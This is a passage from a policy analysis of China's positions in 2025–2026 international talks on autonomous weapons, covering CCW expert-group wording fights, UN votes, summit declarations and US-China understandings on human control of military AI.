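The four qualities appeared again in the draft report of July 2026, this time in a paragraph on measures across a weapon's life cycle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, urged states to keep them. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the paragraph helped to implement the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

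When the GGE met in September, governments disagreed about which terms to use. Britain said on 2 September that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are common technical terms with no distinct legal meaning, according to the United Nations transcript. It took "traceable" to mean that people can reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an output. Because this is close to explainability, Britain suggested keeping only "explainable". Australia wanted systems to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment.

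The next morning, in den Bosch circulated a draft that left out the word "explainable". He had also changed a requirement that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations to one that these "can be understood", because an understanding is "difficult to ensure", according to the United Nations transcript. The change matters for the commander with the drone because the engineers who built a weapon may be able to understand it even if the officer who has to decide whether to stop it cannot.

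According to the United Nations transcript, Chile, Pakistan, Austria and Peru regretted that the word "explainable" had been dropped. The United States preferred to delete the whole sub-paragraph, and Israel agreed, objecting especially to "traceable". Turkey argued that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for any complex system, including a human operator. Pakistan accepted this point and offered to add a qualifier.

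China did not take a side on explainability in that session. Its delegate said China had made concessions but still had "some concerns" about specific paragraphs, without naming them. China was on the list to speak about the disputed paragraph, but in den Bosch postponed the discussion before its turn came.

The GGE adopted its report by consensus the following day. When in den Bosch presented it to the committee preparing the Review Conference, he said that its measures were based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of LAWS "can be understood", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He did not mention explainability, which suggests that the word had not been restored to the text. China welcomed the report's adoption and did not comment on the wording.

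The Red Cross continued to ask for more. On 18 November 2026 the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". In its August working paper, the ICRC had said that meaningful control requires testing and adequate predictability and reliability. As Al-Monitor (2026) reported, it also wants to ban "unpredictable autonomous weapons", whose operators cannot adequately anticipate the effects of using force. Under that rule, unpredictability alone would be enough to prohibit a weapon. China's proposal would ban a weapon only if it had all five listed characteristics, one of which is learning beyond human expectations, and a weapon can be unpredictable without learning.

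## How analysts read the papers, and what China has done

China's papers call for human control without setting a standard for it, and the July 2022 working paper proposes a ban that would cover very few weapons. Some analysts think China is vague on purpose, so that it can build what it likes. Other research suggests that people in China do fear weapons they cannot control. Others see the papers mainly as a bid for influence and a good reputation. A government as large as China's probably contains people with each of these motives. But these motives would sometimes lead China to act in different ways, so its conduct since late 2025 gives some idea of which matters most.

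### Keeping options open

Elsa Kania called China's approach "strategic ambiguity" in 2018, when China was urging a ban on weapons that it defined very narrowly.

In a March 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Gerald Mako quotes a 2024 statement in which China backed a binding treaty only "when conditions are ripe". Mako takes this to mean after states agree on definitions and scope. Because the CCW works by consensus, China has a say in when that happens, and it could support a treaty for decades without having to negotiate one. Mako calls this a comfortable, low-risk position because China can voice humanitarian principles and still develop weapons that people only supervise.

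This behavior makes military sense because nobody knows which autonomous weapons will matter most in ten years, and a cautious planner would not want to give any up now.

If this explanation is right, China is likely to support a treaty in principle, attach conditions, abstain on awkward votes and disclose little. But almost any cautious diplomacy fits that description. The clearest evidence against the explanation would be China agreeing to ban a specific weapon that its army wanted, or to start negotiations before other states had met all its conditions.

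Mako also made a forecast that is easier to check: Chinese delegates would repeat familiar themes in 2026, and the most likely result was small changes to the rolling text, with "modest concessions on terminology around human judgment". This was roughly right. China's delegate told the GGE in September that China had made concessions, and China then joined the consensus on the group's report. But small changes are normal for any body that works by consensus, so the forecast's success is weak evidence about China's motives.

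### Fear of losing control

China may also sincerely hold the positions in its papers. As Kania recognised, commanders who value central control have selfish reasons to dislike a weapon that does not follow orders. In their own journals, where they had little reason to try to impress foreigners, the Chinese defence writers in the CSET study worried about untrustworthy AI. The Chinese delegates Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Ingvild Bode interviewed thought weapons without any human oversight could soon exist.

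*China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022), an article posted by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives some evidence of how such worries might reach the people who write China's papers. It traces Chinese views on AI ethics to a fairly stable group of officials, academics and companies, who form those views partly by working on problems together. An engineer who finds that a recognition system fails in fog could therefore influence an official who has never seen the system.

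However, the article is about AI ethics in general, not weapons. It also describes a group that government actors cultivate and lead. Such a group could bring bad news to the government, but it could just as easily supply expert language for a policy officials have already chosen.

If fear of losing control explains the papers, China should want strict testing and ways to handle accidents with rivals, and it should accept limits on its own army. It should also defend technical safeguards when other governments try to weaken them. China did not take a side when the GGE argued about explainability in September 2026, which is mild evidence against this explanation, although a delegation can care about unreliable weapons and still dislike a particular word.

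### Influence and reputation

The Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, a short commentary from an Indian policy research centre, concludes that China submitted the 2021 military paper because it "wants to project itself as a responsible international player". The commentary also reads the paper as suggesting that countries should perhaps avoid turning AI into weapons. This reading is too generous, since China's paper accepts that countries will develop advanced weapons.

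China's presentation of the paper supports the point about reputation. According to the South China Morning Post, Ambassador Li Song told the 2021 Review Conference that countries, "especially great powers", should exercise restraint in developing AI weapons. Li also said China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority". A rule requiring such restraint could slow down the United States and make China look restrained.

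A government with these aims would launch proposals under its own name and prefer UN forums, where it can win support from developing countries. It would criticise American uses of AI and avoid signing declarations that Western governments had written. It would also want to side with the majority in big votes. These aims can conflict, since other countries write most popular resolutions.

### China's votes in the General Assembly

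The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, usually starting in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. China abstained in the committee in 2023, as Computer Weekly reported, and in the full Assembly in December 2024, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. Mako records that China abstained again in November 2025.

| Vote | What the resolution did | For, against, abstaining | China |
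|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, First Committee | Asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views | 164, 5, 8 | Abstained |
| 2 December 2024, General Assembly | Created a forum to discuss the weapons | 166, 3, 15 | Abstained |
| 6 November 2025, First Committee | Asked CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument | 156, 5, 8 | Abstained |
| 29 October 2026, First Committee | Called on the CCW to advance to negotiations | 163, 5, 9 | Did not vote against |

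China's preference for the CCW might explain its 2024 abstention, because that resolution set up talks outside the convention, but it explains 2025 poorly. That year's draft, L.41, did not order any more outside talks. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), it asked the CCW's parties to work towards completing the GGE's elements "with a view to future negotiation". The campaign found this disappointingly modest. China also could not easily dismiss L.41 as a Western project, since Brazil, Cuba, Sri Lanka and Venezuela were among its sponsors.

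China's other statements that autumn were more favorable to a treaty, at least at first. The *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), posted eight days before the vote on L.41, called the CCW the "most appropriate forum" and supported a binding instrument once conditions were mature. China's CCW working paper (China, 2025), dated 27 November, does not mention a binding instrument. In it, China supports the GGE in "continuing its discussions" and hopes for "substantive progress as soon as possible". The omission may not be a retreat, because the paper covers the whole convention in two pages, including a good deal on landmine clearance.

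China's abstention on L.41 is the best evidence among its recent decisions that it is keeping its options open. The text was mild and 156 governments voted for it, so China could have done the same if it mainly wanted to look responsible or mainly feared uncontrollable weapons. This inference is uncertain for two reasons. L.41 noted the Secretary-General's calls to begin negotiating a binding treaty, and China may have thought it too early for negotiations. And because the United States and Russia voted against L.41, China could abstain and still look more cooperative than either.

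The 2026 resolution was stronger, calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States cast the five votes against it, so China voted in favour, abstained or did not vote.

Whether China votes in favour or abstains matters more than it did in earlier years, because by October 2026 the GGE had agreed on a description of the weapons, which largely met one of the two conditions China had set a year earlier. A vote in favour would suggest that China's conditions were sincere, while another abstention would make them look more like a way to delay. China could still say, though, that states had not settled the scope of regulation, which was its other condition.

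### The A Coruña declaration

On 4 and 5 February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit in A Coruña, Spain, on the responsible use of military AI. Only 35 signed its declaration, and neither China nor the United States was among them. China had endorsed the call to action from the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023, but not the document from the second, held in Seoul in 2024.

According to the official readout that Geopolitechs translated, Li Chijiang, who led China's delegation, told the summit that China would advance "military intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces. Li also promised that China would stay out of an AI arms race and "maintain policy transparency".

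Jin Liang, a reporter for the state newspaper *Beijing Daily*, gave several reasons why China did not sign the declaration. Its principles, such as "responsible use", were vague. It had no mechanism to offset the advantages of countries that developed the technology early, so it might entrench Western dominance. China was also catching up quickly and needed to preserve "strategic space" to develop and deploy military AI.

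Jin was not speaking for the government, but the last reason is close to what Kania and Mako suspect. The complaint about vagueness is odd because China's own papers define so little. Jin also accuses the United States of avoiding explicit obligations in order to keep its "strategic ambiguity" over autonomous weapons. Kania makes almost exactly the same charge against China, and both accusations could be true.

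China's refusal to sign is consistent with wanting to avoid commitments, and also with wanting to write the rules itself. It is harder to explain as an attempt to look responsible, although the American refusal made China's less conspicuous. The refusal is little evidence of whether China fears losing control of its weapons, because a government with that fear might still doubt that a declaration of broad principles would make anyone's weapons safer.

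### The defence ministry on "human primacy"

The following month, China's defence ministry went further than the diplomats' papers in one respect. Its spokesperson, Jiang Bin, said on 11 March that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Jiang also criticised "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death", warning that this could lead to "technological runaway".

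Taken literally, that criticism covers any weapon that picks human targets by itself. China's July 2022 working paper would treat some of those weapons as acceptable, as long as they complied with the law and people could suspend them. Jiang did not say that China had changed this position or describe any limit on its own forces.

This statement is useful because it comes from the defence ministry, whereas the papers come from diplomats. But Jiang was answering a reporter's question about reports that the American military wanted technology companies to allow unrestricted use of their AI, and that it had used AI extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang gave much the same warning against seeking military dominance that Li Song had given in 2021. The reply looks more like an effort to win an argument with Washington than an account of how China's army controls its weapons.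 The fear of "runaway" may still be sincere, even if the criticism is also convenient.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Seven other countries wanted to finish a draft in 2027.

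Schialer's proposal had majority support early in the week, but by Thursday evening states had put all its main provisions in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. On the last night its supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the eventual agreement to "elaborate" an instrument a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

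Løvold blames Russia and the United States for the weak result. ABC News also reported that activists accused military powers such as those two of blocking stronger language. Neither account names China as an obstacle, but that is not good evidence that China wanted a protocol. Much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, and a delegation that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another blocks it.

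Even open support for a protocol would have been ambiguous that week, because Russia was refusing to accept the word "negotiate". China could have backed a treaty and earned some goodwill, fairly confident that none would follow. Its behaviour would be much more informative if Russia and the United States dropped their objections and China had to decide whether the talks went ahead.

The result also suits China's October 2025 position, because states have two more years to discuss the scope of an instrument.

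### Understandings with the United States

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This understanding was separate from the talks in Geneva, where delegates were arguing over the last drafts at the time.

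Bessent said at one point in the interview that the agreement would have humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version could require a person to take part whenever a weapon chooses a target. The second would let a general order an offensive and leave every later choice of target to software.

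Being "involved" is also weaker than the human control China demands in its papers. Bessent's remarks are weak evidence of what Xi accepted, because they are an American official's summary on television, not an agreed text.

Xi's earlier understanding with Joe Biden was narrower and clearer. When they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the two presidents affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House and China's official summary of the meeting both reported this. Neither side gave up much, because leaders already want to keep that decision for themselves. The understanding doesn't cover conventional weapons, such as a drone that selects trucks as targets.

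Neither understanding is a treaty, and neither appears to include a way to check compliance. They do show that Xi has been willing to discuss human control of military AI with China's main rival as well as at the UN. This could reflect a fear of accidents, a wish to look statesmanlike, or both. The promises are so general that a government could make them and still keep its options open.

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, China and the United States announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This more practical agreement is better evidence that China worries about losing control, because a government has little use for an incident channel unless it thinks incidents might happen. The channel was not specifically for weapons, though, and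 China could use it without restricting any of its own weapons.

### Weapons reviews that outsiders cannot check

China's conduct at conferences is only indirect evidence of how it treats its own weapons. Its legal reviews of new weapons would be more direct evidence, but outsiders see little of them. Mako notes that outside oversight is limited and comes from bodies such as the Red Cross, UN fact-finding missions and the International Criminal Court. None of these bodies has the right to inspect a Chinese weapon before China uses it, and China has not joined the court.

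Autonomous weapons are especially hard to inspect. Two drones with the same airframe, radio and warhead may differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval, and an update could remove that requirement overnight. China could show visitors that an operator can suspend a drone's attack, but they would learn only that this worked with that day's software and a good radio link. To find out more, they would have to examine the code, which might also teach them how to defeat the drone. Jin writes in the *Beijing Daily* article that countries fear rivals will break rules nobody can verify, so each has a reason not to bind itself.

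Mako thinks this secrecy leaves serious doubts about whether existing law can restrain China's weapons. The worry is fair, but the secrecy is poor evidence of China's motives, because other major powers are secretive too, and even a government that tested its weapons strictly would want to hide the results from its enemies.

China could publish its review procedure without exposing any weapon's design. It could say who carries out the reviews, whether they can stop the army from buying a weapon, and whether a software update requires a new review. Publishing this would help a government look responsible, but it would also let other states hold that government to its own rules, so one that wanted to keep its options open would be reluctant. Publication would also be a simple way for China to keep the promise of "policy transparency" it made in A Coruña.
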